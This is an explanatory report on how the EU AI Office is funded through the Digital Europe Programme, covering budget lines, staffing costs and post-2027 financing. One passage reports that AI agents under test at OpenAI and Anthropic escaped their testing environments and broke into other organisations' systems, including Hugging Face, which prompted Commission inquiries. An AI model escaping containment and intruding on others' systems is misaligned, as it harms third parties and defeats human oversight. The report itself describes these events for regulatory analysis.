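# How the Digital Europe Programme funds the European AI Office

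## What the AI Office does and which rule pays for it

The European Artificial Intelligence Office, or AI Office, is the part of the European Commission that implements and enforces the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. It also supervises the companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which developers can build into many products. The office belongs to DG CONNECT, the Commission department for communications networks, content and technology, rather than being a separate agency, and it has no budget of its own. The Commission's administrative budget pays the salaries of its permanent officials, while the Digital Europe Programme, an EU spending programme for digital technology, pays for its contract staff and operations.

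The rule behind this arrangement is Article 8 of the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024). The Decision took effect on 21 February 2024, before the AI Act became law. EU legislators had reached a political agreement on the Act the previous December, and the Commission wanted preparations to start at once, so the Decision refers throughout to a "forthcoming Regulation". The office's legal start date is 21 February, but some official pages give a later one. For example, data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* dates the launch to June 2024.

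### Enforcing and promoting

The office has had both enforcement and promotion work from the beginning. For enforcement, the Commission's Decision requires it to build tools and benchmarks for evaluating general-purpose models, watch for unforeseen risks, investigate possible infringements and help draft guidelines. It also runs the secretariat of the AI Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the Act. For promotion, it must support the development and use of trustworthy AI, work with start-ups and follow the market. It is also responsible for international cooperation.

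Promoting AI is a substantial part of the office's work. The Commission announced the office in a press release, *Commission launches AI innovation package to support Artificial Intelligence startups and SMEs* (2024), alongside cheaper access to supercomputers for young companies and new funding for generative AI. The Commission's web page *European AI Office* lists six units, which share more than 125 staff. Going by their names, two of them (Regulation and Compliance, and AI Safety) do mainly regulatory work. The others cover robotics and research excellence, innovation policy, AI for societal good, and health. Spending on the AI Office is therefore not a reliable measure of what enforcement costs, because a given sum may have gone to robotics instead.

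The AI omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act that the EU adopted in 2026, expanded the office's enforcement work to include certain finished AI systems as well as the models underneath them. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the office now enforces the bans on harmful practices and the transparency rules when the same company provides both the system and its underlying model, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities handle most other systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor handles those that EU institutions use.

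### Powers over general-purpose models

Providers of new general-purpose models have had legal duties since 2 August 2025. They must all document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. The office could only ask for cooperation in the first year, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to compel compliance. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm bulletin WSGR Data Advisor.

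The powers legally belong to the Commission as a whole. Article 88 of the Act, which Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* reproduces, gives the Commission exclusive authority over these providers and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. The Act's references to the office mean the Commission.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the office's powers as a sequence. The office can first require documents and information. If those do not settle the matter, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists raises an alert, it can evaluate the model itself. It can then require corrective measures, up to withdrawing the model from the market. These powers are backed by a fine of up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet,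 Google's parent company, Christoph puts the 3% at more than €9 billion.

Evaluating models takes more of the office's own resources than any of its other powers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the office request source code, model weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine a model's behaviour), access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and in principle every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The office may also tell the provider to switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the test. The Commission can appoint outside experts from a standing list, from the scientific panel or through a procedure under the Financial Regulation, the EU's general rulebook for its money. Making use of this access requires expertise, so the office needs skilled staff or a budget for outside experts,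 and usually some of both.

Under the same regulation, the Commission may request information, evaluate a model or demand measures before it opens formal proceedings that could end in a fine. In urgent cases, it may also order interim measures before proceedings open. After the Commission sends a provider its preliminary findings, the provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing.

### How the office has used them

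The AI Office still prefers dialogue to formal enforcement. On a question-and-answer page, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue falls short.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after these powers began, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so he has seen the process from the providers' side. He reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information" but were more complex than the title suggests, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models.

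That week, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The Commission separately sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published the training-data summary or had ignored informal queries. A company that does not answer a request can expect a second one, and then a fine.

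Christoph had argued in May that early requests to every signatory of the Code of Practice, the voluntary guide to complying with the Act's rules on models, would set a routine baseline for supervision. But Virkkunen said the Commission did not send its security questions to all providers, because the office had already been in close dialogue with some of them.

The harder cases came from accidents over the summer, when AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their testing environments and broke into other organisations' systems, including the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. In October, the Commission sent both companies requests for information (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It asked how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies have since changed in their safety practices (Uuk,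 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

It is unclear whether the Act covers these events. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether it does, because the Act exempts research and the models escaped during tests. Stanciuc cites people familiar with the matter who counter that the incidents could show a failure of risk assessment during internal research. By 6 December 2026 the Commission was still assessing the replies, and Bloomberg had reported that formal proceedings might open that month or in January. The office had so far used only the first and cheapest of its powers in its two most prominent cases.

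### What the Digital Europe Programme was for

The Digital Europe Programme, which pays for much of this, was created to bring digital technology to businesses, citizens and public administrations, according to EUR-Lex's official plain-language summary, *Digital Europe programme (2021–2027)*. Its legal basis is *Regulation (EU) 2021/694 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), dated 29 April 2021. The Commission had proposed the AI Act only that month, so the regulation was written before the AI Office existed.

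The programme has about €8.2 billion for 2021-2027 and six "specific objectives", which cover supercomputing, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity, digital skills, the wider use of digital technology, and semiconductors (added in 2023). Specific Objective 2, on AI, aims to build up European data resources and libraries of algorithms, open them to companies and public bodies, equip and connect testing facilities in the member states, and help firms bring AI products to market. The Commission must set ethical requirements for the projects it funds under this objective and can cut off funding to those that break them, but this oversight applies only to funded projects. The objective does not cover supervising companies like OpenAI, which may never have applied for a grant.

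A programme meant to spread AI therefore funds the office that polices it. That purpose clearly covers the office's promotional work, but it fits the investigations less closely. The Commission would probably answer that enforcement also helps adoption, and it presented the start of enforcement in August 2026 as a way to give people and businesses more confidence in AI. That is a reasonable defence of the policy, but the budget is fixed, so money spent on supervision is not available for deployment.

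### Article 8, clause by clause

The first of Article 8's three paragraphs covers officials, the permanent civil servants of the EU. They must come from DG CONNECT staff who already work on the subject or whom the department has "redeployed". Redeployment means moving existing people or money to a new task instead of adding more. The paragraph created no posts, so each official redeployed to the AI Office left another part of DG CONNECT with one fewer. DG CONNECT can still compete with other departments for more staff, because the paragraph applies "without prejudice to the annual allocation procedure", the yearly round in which the Commission divides staff among its departments.

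The second paragraph covers "external statutory staff", people who work under the EU's staff rules without being officials. In practice, most are contract agents. Their cost comes from the Digital Europe Programme's support expenditure, the part of the budget that pays for running the programme. The Commission redeployed this money too, taking it from the programme's other running costs.

The type of contract determines which budget pays for a member of staff. Officials are paid from the EU budget's administrative heading, and each occupies a post on a list that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, approve with each annual budget. The number of posts is the binding limit on hiring officials. Contract agents do not occupy these posts, so the Commission can hire them wherever it has money that it may lawfully spend on staff, including a programme's support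 expenditure. The limit on contract agents is therefore the amount of money available, which is often easier to increase than the number of posts when an office needs machine-learning engineers quickly.

Seconded national experts are member state employees whom their home administration lends to the Commission. The home employer normally keeps paying their salary, and the Commission adds an allowance. Article 8 does not mention them by name, and because they remain in national employment, the words "external statutory staff" do not clearly include them.

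The second paragraph is also a slightly awkward fit with the programme's own law. The Digital Europe regulation lets the Commission use the fund for technical and administrative assistance "for the implementation of the Programme", and gives monitoring, audit and evaluation as examples. That clearly covers someone who manages AI grants, but less obviously someone who investigates a model provider under a different law, although the list of examples is open-ended.

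Under the third paragraph, the office's operational expenditure is funded from Specific Objective 2. Operational expenditure covers actions, such as grants, studies and services that the Commission buys in, rather than the running of a programme. A contract with an outside laboratory to build tests for dangerous capabilities would presumably count. Specific Objective 2 also funds testing facilities and data projects across the member states.

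Article 8 lists the sources of the AI Office's funding but does not set an amount, a minimum share or an order of priority between the office and other activities funded from the same sources.

### Why the office has no accounts

The money is hard to trace largely because the AI Office is "not a European Office within the meaning of the Financial Regulation", as a footnote in the Decision states. European offices in that sense, such as the EU's Publications Office, have their own budget line and an annex that itemises their spending. Agencies such as ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, have their own budgets and publish annual accounts, which the European Court of Auditors examines.

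The AI Office has no title of its own in the EU budget and no separate accounts, because the Decision makes it part of DG CONNECT's administrative structure and subject to that department's annual management plan. Its officials' pay comes from the Commission's general salary budget. Its contract staff are paid from the same support line as the people who run the rest of the Digital Europe Programme, and its studies and evaluations are budgeted together with the AI grants. A single figure for "the AI Office's budget" can therefore only be an estimate, or the Commission's own statement of how much of those shared lines it has set aside for the office.

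## How to find the office's money in the EU budget

The AI Office has no accounts of its own, so a reader has to trace its money through documents that EU institutions write for other purposes. The seven-year financial framework sets spending ceilings, the annual budget divides each year's money into numbered lines, and the Digital Europe work programme divides some of those lines into grants and purchases. Tender notices and contracts then show who receives the money. The amounts become more specific at each step, but neither the budget lines nor the work programme's spending tables contain a total for the office.

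### Ceilings, drafts and line numbers

The multiannual financial framework sets a yearly ceiling for each heading of EU spending. Heading 1 covers the single market, innovation and digital policy, and includes the Digital Europe Programme. Heading 7 covers administration, including officials' salaries. The European Commission's *Draft amending budget No 1 to the general budget for 2024* (2024) shows that in early 2024 heading 1 had a margin of €104.6 million under its ceiling, which had to serve every programme in the heading. The Commission said heading 7 had no margin for additional staff.

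Within these ceilings, the Commission proposes a draft budget each year, the Council and the Parliament each take a position on it, and the two then negotiate a joint text. One document can therefore show several amounts for the same line. In a joint text, the adopted amount is in the column headed "Conciliation", the name for these final negotiations.

The line numbers follow a fixed pattern. Line 02 01 30 01 pays for the office's contract staff. In that number, "02" is the budget title for strategic investments, "01" is its chapter on administrative support, "30" is the Digital Europe Programme and the last "01" is the Commission's own support spending. A neighbouring item, 02 01 30 73, covers the programme's contribution to an executive agency, not the office's payroll. In 02 04 03, "04" is the chapter for Digital Europe's actions and "03" is artificial intelligence, the programme's Specific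 Objective 2.

| Budget line | 2025 (adopted) | 2026 (adopted) |
|---|---|---|
| 02 01 30 01, support expenditure | €19,175,251 | €19,176,608 |
| 02 04 03, artificial intelligence: commitments | €175,536,000 | €136,602,000 |
| 02 04 03, artificial intelligence: payments | €296,074,677 | €253,412,747 |

These amounts come from the Council of the EU's *Joint text on the general budget of the European Union* (2025). The European Parliament voted on that text on 26 November 2025, according to its *2026 budgetary procedure* (2025). The 2025 column includes changes the institutions made during the year.

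The 2024 figures are in the adopted budget, published in the Official Journal of 22 February 2024. The amending budget a week later left the total for heading 1 unchanged. For 2027, the Commission issued its proposal in July 2026 as *Draft The Union's annual budget for the 2027 financial year* (2026). The Council of the EU settled its position on 4 September, according to its *Draft general budget of the European Union for the financial year 2027* (2026). Both documents give draft amounts. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, publishes the line-by-line figures for each year.

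### The line that pays for contract staff

Budget line 02 01 30 01 existed before the AI Office did. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it expected national authorities to do almost all the enforcement and estimated that the EU level would need only 10 officials and temporary staff. The political agreement of December 2023 gave the Commission a much larger role. It now estimated that it would need 100 people from 2025, 20 in permanent posts and 80 as external staff. It planned to fill the permanent posts by internal redeployment and to charge the external staff and IT costs to Digital Europe.

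Paying the AI Office's external staff from a Digital Europe Programme budget line required a change to the line's "budget remark", the text that defines what its money may pay for. The European Commission proposed the change in February 2024 as part of an amending budget that mainly dealt with other matters, such as new budget lines for aid to Ukraine. The European Parliament (2024) described the change's purpose as covering "the costs of external staff required for the Artificial Intelligence Office". The change allowed the Commission to pay those staff from the line but added no money to the programme.

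The budget remark names the AI Act, not the AI Office. The Council of the EU's *2025 budgetary procedure* (2024) reproduces the draft 2025 budget, in which the line covers external staff "in particular in the context of the Artificial Intelligence Act". The remark lists contract staff, seconded national experts and agency staff, which resolves, at least for budget purposes, the doubt that Article 8 of the founding Decision leaves about national experts. The line also pays for conferences, studies, translation, IT systems and audits across the whole programme. It can pay outside contractors for technical and administrative assistance but not for "public authority tasks", so the Commission presumably could not use it to hire a consultancy to decide whether a company had broken the law.

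A separate line would have made the office's staff costs visible. The Commission's amending budget refers to a "new budget line to be created" under Digital Europe, but the Commission instead proposed widening the remark on the existing line. Supervision of very large online platforms under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content, does have its own line (02 20 03 05), although the 2025 and 2026 budgets give it only a token entry with no amount.

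Before the plan took effect, several member states, including Denmark, Finland and Sweden, asked how the Commission would redistribute the programme's money and wanted assurance that the office would have enough staff. They raised these concerns at a meeting between the Commission and national diplomats around the end of January 2024, according to minutes reported in Kroet's *Commission's staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals*. The Commission replied that the 2021-2027 framework had not provided for additional financing. This explains why an existing programme had to pay for the office, but neither the reply nor the budget lines show which of the programme's activities would lose money.

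By the autumn of that year, the Council of the EU had proposed cutting the same line. The Commission had asked for €19.2 million for 2025, and the Council proposed €12.2 million, a reduction of 36%. The Parliament backed the Commission's figure, which was kept in the final budget. The comparison of positions gives no reason for the proposed cut. The €7 million comes to about €87,000 for each of the 80 external staff then planned, a plausible yearly cost for a contract agent. The Council may therefore have been aiming at the AI Act staff specifically, though that is only a guess from the arithmetic. Governments that had asked in January for an adequately staffed office were now proposing, through the Council, to cut the line that pays for much of its staff.

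For 2026, the Commission requested an increase of only €1,357 for the support line, and the Council accepted it. The equivalent lines for the Connecting Europe Facility, the EU's infrastructure programme, rose by about 2%. The AI Office's line stayed almost flat in cash terms even though the Commission's work grew that August, when it gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models. Spending on the AI Office may still have risen, because the Commission could have cut other costs on the line to pay for more AI staff.

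### Commitments and payments on the AI line

The AI line has two amounts for each year, commitments and payments, because its projects take several years. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Council gives green light to the EU's annual budget for 2026* explains that commitments are legally binding promises to spend money on such projects, while payments cover bills from promises the EU made that year or earlier. The support line has a single amount because it mostly pays for expenses, such as salaries, that fall due within the year.

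On the AI line, the EU could commit €136.6 million in new money in 2026 but pay out €253.4 million, much of it presumably for older projects. Quoting the payments figure as the year's new AI funding overstates it by 86%. Comparing 2025 commitments with 2026 payments is even more misleading, because the line seems to grow by 44% when new commitments fell by 22%.

Article 8 charges the office's operational spending to this line, but the line's remark does not mention the office or the AI Act. In the draft 2025 budget, as reproduced by the Council of the EU, the remark covers only the objective's deployment work and refers to the Digital Services Act package. A reader who searched the budget for "Artificial Intelligence Act" would therefore find the line for contract staff but could easily miss the one that pays for model evaluations.

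The published amounts exclude contributions from outside the EU. For 2025, the draft listed €4.9 million from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway and €6.2 million from candidate countries and potential candidates in the western Balkans. The support line had about €1 million from the same sources. Because of these small sums, the total in the next document is higher than the one in the budget.

### What the work programme adds

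A work programme turns a budget line into planned grants and purchases. The current one is the European Commission's *Digital Europe Work Programme 2025-2027* (2026), which the Commission amended in October 2025 and March 2026. It divides the Specific Objective 2 budget as follows, in millions of euros.

| Year | Grants | Tenders | Through other bodies | Total available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 184.5 | 28.1 | 0 | 186.5 |
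| 2026 | 84.4 | 59.2 | 0 | 171.4 |
| 2027 | 87.5 | 27.2 | 73.6 | 220.7 |

The rows do not add up to their totals. Planned spending exceeds the money available by €26 million in 2025 and is below it in the other two years. According to a footnote in the programme, contributions from non-EU countries will resolve any imbalance. The 2025 grants figure is misprinted as "184.500.00" in the consolidated version and is probably €184.5 million.

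The work programme's total for 2025 closely matches the annual budget. The budget line's €175.5 million plus €11.1 million in outside contributions comes to €186.6 million, compared with €186.5 million in the work programme. For 2026, however, the work programme's total is €34.8 million higher than the commitments in the adopted budget, far more than outside contributions would normally explain.

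The 2026 total is probably out of date. The Commission based the programme's overall budget on provisional financial planning, and counted contributions only from countries whose association agreements were in force before December 2024. The adopted 2026 budget has €18.7 million for digital skills, compared with €55.5 million in the work programme, and €338.6 million for EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, compared with €288 million. It looks as though money moved from AI and skills to supercomputers after the Commission drew up the totals. The planned grants and tenders for 2026 come to €143.6 million. That is much closer to the adopted line, so it is the better guide to what the Commission could start that year.

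The apparent growth in the AI objective in 2027 seems to come from Destination Earth rather than from the AI Office. Destination Earth is a project to build a digital twin of the planet for climate and disaster planning, and European space and weather organisations run it. A third of the AI objective's 2027 total, €73.6 million, will go through other bodies. The programme's first objective, supercomputing, has €46.4 million to spend through other bodies over the three years. Together these sums almost exactly match the €120 million that the work programme sets aside for Destination Earth.

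### Where AI Act work fits in

The European Commission lists enforcement of the AI Act among the work programme's aims, but in the same bullet point as generative AI applications, AI in healthcare and test beds for virtual worlds. This part of the programme supports the Apply AI Strategy, the Commission's plan to speed up AI adoption.

The programme's largest items are all for deployment. It allocates €87.3 million to the Apply AI activities, which include medical imaging and generative AI in public administration, and €272.2 million to European Digital Innovation Hubs, which help companies and public bodies adopt digital technology. Data spaces and cloud projects receive €192.8 million (€192.3 million in the summary table, one of several small mismatches between the programme's text and tables). Some of these items also receive money from other objectives, so they do not add up to the total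 for Specific Objective 2. No item in the summary table of large investments is for the AI Act.

The list of grant topics does not name the AI Act either. The closest title, "Digital solutions for regulatory compliance through data", belongs to the programme's work on data. This suggests that the office's operational money is mainly in the tenders column, since an office that needs model evaluations or technical studies would normally buy them rather than award a grant. Tenders under Specific Objective 2 come to €114.4 million over three years, about a fifth of the objective's total, but that sum also covers purchases unrelated to the Act. The AI chapter of the work programme describes the individual actions, and those whose type is "procurement" are the place to start looking for AI Act spending.

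Digital Europe is a programme for technology deployment, but besides funding the AI Office, it pays for work on other EU laws. The same work programme funds a reporting platform for the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products. Its €22.2 million for support measures includes help with the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms.

### From a planned purchase to a contract

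Several steps separate a planned amount from money spent. For the office's tender for technical assistance on AI safety, the work programme shows the action that authorises this kind of purchase, with a budget and a year. The Commission then publishes a call for tenders, which divides the work into lots and usually sets a maximum value for each. After choosing the suppliers, it publishes an award notice with their names and the contract values. Its Financial Transparency System, a public database of recipients of EU money, later lists the commitments to each supplier.

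The amount can change at every stage. The work programme may group several purchases into one action. The tender sets a maximum, but the Commission may spend less, particularly under a framework contract, where it orders work as needed. It may spend nothing on a lot if no suitable company bids. The award notice is therefore better evidence of what the office has bought than the tender announcement. The tender's reference number is the most reliable way to connect these documents, because the action's title in the work programme may differ from the call's title.

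### The €46.5 million and other misleading totals

People often put the office's starting budget at €46.5 million. The Commission does not use that figure in its 2024 amending budget when it explains how it would pay for the office, and the figure matches neither of the two budget lines in 2025 or 2026. A more promising place to look for it is the revised legislative financial statement that the Commission sent to the Parliament and the Council on 9 January 2024. Such statements estimate the staff and money that a law needs.

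That statement covers 2024 to 2027, so the €46.5 million could be a four-year total or an annual budget. Spread over four years, it would be €11.6 million a year, which the existing lines could plausibly cover. As an annual budget, it would be more than twice the support line, so most of it would have to come from the AI line or from officials' salaries. Comparing the figure with another regulator's budget is not safe without a document showing which period and costs it covers.

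The larger figures are more misleading. The €8.2 billion covers all of Digital Europe, and the three yearly totals for Specific Objective 2, about €579 million together, consist largely of grants to hospitals, companies and public bodies. A grant for medical imaging may count as part of the office's promotional work, but it does not pay anyone to investigate a model provider.

The public figures support a rough upper limit on what the office's contract staff and purchases cost Digital Europe in 2026. The support line had €19.2 million that year, and the planned tenders under Specific Objective 2 came to €59.2 million. If the office buys its outside services through tenders, as seems likely, the total could not have been much more than €78 million. The real amount is probably well below that, because both sums also pay for other things, which neither the budget nor the work programme's spending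 tables separate from the office's costs. The limit excludes the salaries of the office's officials, which are somewhere in heading 7.

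## How to work out what new posts cost, and who pays after 2027

The budget lines combine the AI Office's costs with those of other work, but when the Commission proposes a law, it has to estimate the cost of new tasks separately in a legislative financial statement attached to the proposal. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), proposed that November, is a useful example because all the spending in its statement is for the office's new tasks.

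### The new tasks and the 53 posts

The main new task was supervising AI systems, a responsibility that the omnibus transferred to the office from national authorities. This means examining documents, training data and sometimes source code, following up serious incidents and complaints, and imposing penalties. The Commission also estimated the cost of assessing the safety of some high-risk systems before they go on sale, and of running an EU-level "regulatory sandbox", where companies can try out AI systems under supervision before launch. It expected the sandbox to open in 2028.

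The European Commission estimated that this work would need 53 full-time equivalent staff. It planned to redeploy 15 people: five officials, five contract agents with legal and procedural skills, three contract agents for the sandbox and two people to manage IT tools. The other 38 posts would be new, because the office's existing staff were already fully occupied with the AI Act. The Commission set this cost against savings for member states, which would no longer have to supervise the same systems.

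### What one post costs

The statement contains these amounts, in millions of euros.

| | 2026 | 2027 | After 2027, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support line 02 01 30 01: external staff | 2.429 | 4.858 | no breakdown |
| Support line 02 01 30 01: other administrative costs | 0.213 | 1.425 | no breakdown |
| Support line 02 01 30 01: total | 2.642 | 6.283 | 7.283 |
| AI line 02 04 03: commitments | 0.500 | 0.500 | none |
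| Heading 7: officials and related costs | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| Total | 4.107 | 7.748 | 8.248 |

The cost of a post is the staff amount for a full year divided by the number of posts. For external staff, the calculation uses 2027 because the 2026 amount covers only six months. Dividing €4.858 million by 48 posts gives about €101,000 a year. For officials, €0.940 million of the heading 7 amount is for staff, and dividing it by five posts gives €188,000 a year. An official therefore costs almost twice as much as an external staff member.

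These are planning averages, so they do not show what the office could offer a particular machine-learning engineer. The €101,000 is also an average across 43 contract agents and five seconded national experts, so it does not show the rate for either group. The total would be the same if each agent cost €101,000 and each expert €103,000, or if each agent cost €106,000 and each expert €60,000.

Dividing the whole support-line amount for 2027 by 48 gives a higher figure, €131,000, because that amount also includes other administrative costs. Those costs rise almost sevenfold between 2026 and 2027, although the period of employment only doubles. The statement does not explain this rise, or the extra €1 million a year after 2027. Part of that million may replace the €0.5 million a year from the AI line, which stops after 2027.

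The average also gives an estimate of the office's older costs. At €101,000 each, the 80 external staff that the Commission planned in 2024 would cost about €8.1 million a year, or 42% of the 2026 support line. This estimate assumes that the Commission filled every post, but it is more informative than attributing the whole line to the office.

### Why the statement has both 38 and 48 posts

The text of the statement refers to 38 additional posts, while a footnote to the budget table gives a cost for "48 additional FTEs". The difference is the ten external staff whom the Commission planned to redeploy. The table covers everyone who would do the new work, including people already on the payroll. For example, it includes €0.940 million a year under heading 7 for five officials, all of whom were to come from existing staff.

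The footnote's word "additional" is therefore misleading if it means new recruits. At the average rate, the 38 new posts would cost about €3.8 million a year and the ten redeployed staff about €1 million. That €1 million is new spending only if the Commission replaces those ten people in their old jobs. The full cost of the new tasks includes all 53 posts, although 38 people are joining the office.

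### Where the money comes from

The Digital Europe Programme got no extra money for any of this. For 2026, the European Commission planned to take the €2.642 million from the existing support line, which meant freeing about 14% of that line from other uses. The support line is almost flat in the 2026 budget, which is consistent with that plan.

For 2027, it planned to move the full €6.283 million from Specific Objective 2, the programme's AI budget, to the support line. Money that could have paid for AI projects would instead pay for staff and their administrative costs. The sum is 4.6% of the AI line's 2026 commitments and 2.8% of the work programme's larger total for 2027, or 4.3% of that total without the money apparently meant for Destination Earth.

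The transfer is small relative to the AI line, but it would increase the support line by about a third. The Commission justified the transfer by saying that the omnibus contributes to one of Digital Europe's main aims, "accelerating AI development and deployment in Europe". This justification fits the sandbox better than the enforcement work.

The €0.5 million a year for operations was not new either. According to the statement's footnotes, the Digital Europe work programme had already earmarked it for the AI Office. It is one of the few published figures for the office's operational spending, but it covers only the omnibus tasks. The statement includes no money for new IT systems, because the Commission hoped to extend tools it was already developing for the AI Act.

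### What the law and the 2027 budget changed

The Parliament and the Council adopted the omnibus as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the number given in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and the office's new powers applied from 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The Commission had budgeted for six months of external staff in 2026, close to the five months left in the year when the powers took effect.

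The financial statement accompanied the proposal and does not bind the institutions that set the budget. The final text, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), adds a paragraph to Article 64 of the AI Act that requires "adequate resources" for the office's enforcement work. The paragraph sets no number of posts or amount of money, and it applies "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure". The office can cite it when asking for money, but the institutions still decide the amount in the annual budget.

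The law's introduction also calls for "a sufficient number of permanent personnel" with technical expertise. That fits poorly with the Commission's plan, in which only five of the 53 posts were for officials and all 38 new posts were for external staff. Employing officials in all 48 external posts would require 48 more permanent posts and, at the statement's rates, cost about €9 million a year instead of €4.9 million.

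The legislators also changed the office's tasks, so the November 2025 estimate no longer matches them exactly. They excluded some systems, including those for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, but added systems whose developer belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. They gave the office four months to answer national authorities that ask it to investigate a suspected infringement. They also required the Commission to delegate pre-market assessments to independent testing organisations known as notified bodies, which the proposal had made optional. This delegation should spare the office some of the work that the Commission had costed.

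The Commission planned to request the €6.283 million transfer in the 2027 budget. In September 2026, the Council of the EU proposed cutting €55 million from the Commission's draft for Digital Europe. It also wanted to hold non-salary costs on support lines at their 2026 level. That could have affected the €1.425 million for other administrative costs, but not the pay of the 48 staff.

The Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 11 November. It provides for €199.7 billion in commitments across the whole EU budget, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Budgetary procedure 2027* (2026). The Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November, as Votemap's *Final vote on the EU budget for 2027* records. The total is too broad to show whether the budget still includes the AI Office's transfer.

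In the joint text, the Council of the EU gave up a €12.3 million cut to a support line of Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, and accepted the Commission's full request of €89.7 million. The negotiators may have treated Digital Europe's support line the same way, but the Horizon Europe decision is only indirect evidence of that. Readers can check directly in line 02 01 30 01 of the adopted 2027 budget. If the line's other costs stayed the same, a full transfer would raise it from €19.2 million to about €25.5 million.

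### Who pays after 2027

The European Commission describes 2026 and 2027 as a start-up period, followed by full-scale operation with no end date. It puts the continuing cost at €7.283 million a year on the Digital Europe support line. But the programme ends in 2027, so the office would reach full scale just as its main source of money for contract staff runs out. The amount after 2027 is therefore an estimate of need, and the money will have to come from another budget line.

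In July 2025, the Commission proposed merging Digital Europe and about a dozen other programmes into a European Competitiveness Fund for 2028-2034. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission 2028-2034 budget proposal includes substantial increase for cyber, digital programmes*, the wider aim is to make the EU budget more flexible and streamlined, and the proposal would also raise digital spending considerably.

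A larger digital budget would make the office's €7.3 million easier to find, but it would not reserve the money. To continue the present arrangement, the new fund would need a support line that can lawfully pay for AI Act enforcement staff. The Commission had to widen the description of a Digital Europe line to allow this in 2024, and it could seek similar wording again. The fund's flexibility could make it easier for the Commission to move money to the office when supervision becomes urgent, but also to take money away when another priority becomes urgent. A broader fund could also make the office's spending even harder to trace.

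The fund's final size depends on negotiations that were still under way in late 2026. In June, Cyprus, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, proposed the first negotiating figures, according to Science|Business' *EU governments say they want to reduce spending*. The article focuses on Horizon Europe, which could be one of the main losers. Every member state must agree to the seven-year framework, and the Parliament must consent. If they miss the deadline, the EU treaties extend the 2027 spending ceilings, but this does not renew programmes that have expired.

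The administrative budget could instead fund the permanent staff that legislators have called for, but it has been under pressure throughout the current framework. The laws the Commission has proposed since 2021 required more than 1,660 extra full-time posts across the EU administration, and the institutions covered them only by redeploying people. Unless the next framework eases that pressure, the AI Office will probably keep relying on contract staff paid from a spending programme.

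### Charging the companies

The EU could also charge the companies the office supervises. Article 43 of the Digital Services Act already requires the Commission to charge very large online platforms and search engines a yearly supervisory fee. The Commission estimates what its supervision will cost and divides that amount between the services according to their average monthly users in the EU. No provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income from the previous year. The fees go towards supervision, which probably explains why the corresponding budget line has only a token entry.

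The AI omnibus has narrower charges. The European Commission proposed that companies pay for the testing of high-risk systems that need an outside assessment before sale. When a notified body does the testing, the company pays that body directly. Since the final law makes delegation to notified bodies compulsory, most of this money will presumably never reach the office. The Commission did not count on it for salaries either, as its financial statement leaves the column for staff "to be financed from fees" empty.

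The European Parliament and Council of the EU added a potentially more valuable power in the new Article 75a, which lets the office reclaim the full cost of supervision and enforcement, including staff costs, in cases of non-compliance. This could recover a large part of the cost of a long investigation. But it is a poor basis for hiring, because the office must pay its investigators before it knows whether a company has broken the rules. Routine monitoring and investigations that find nothing wrong would still need public money. It is less clear whether the office could recover its costs when a company settles by making binding commitments, since the office may then close the case without a finding of non-compliance.

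Article 75a covers the AI systems that the omnibus assigned to the office, not its separate work on general-purpose models, so cost recovery would not pay for a model evaluation under the original AI Act rules. Fines under the new powers do not pay for that work either, because they go into the EU's general budget. That may be for the best, since an office that kept its fines would have a financial reason to impose them, and its income would fall if companies complied.

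A yearly fee on model providers would avoid that problem because it would not depend on finding an infringement. It would also charge the companies whose products create the work, and leave more of Digital Europe's money, or its successor's, for AI projects. The fee would be small for the largest developers. If ten companies split the full €8.2 million annual cost of the omnibus tasks equally, each would pay about €825,000. Supervising general-purpose models would cost more on top of that.

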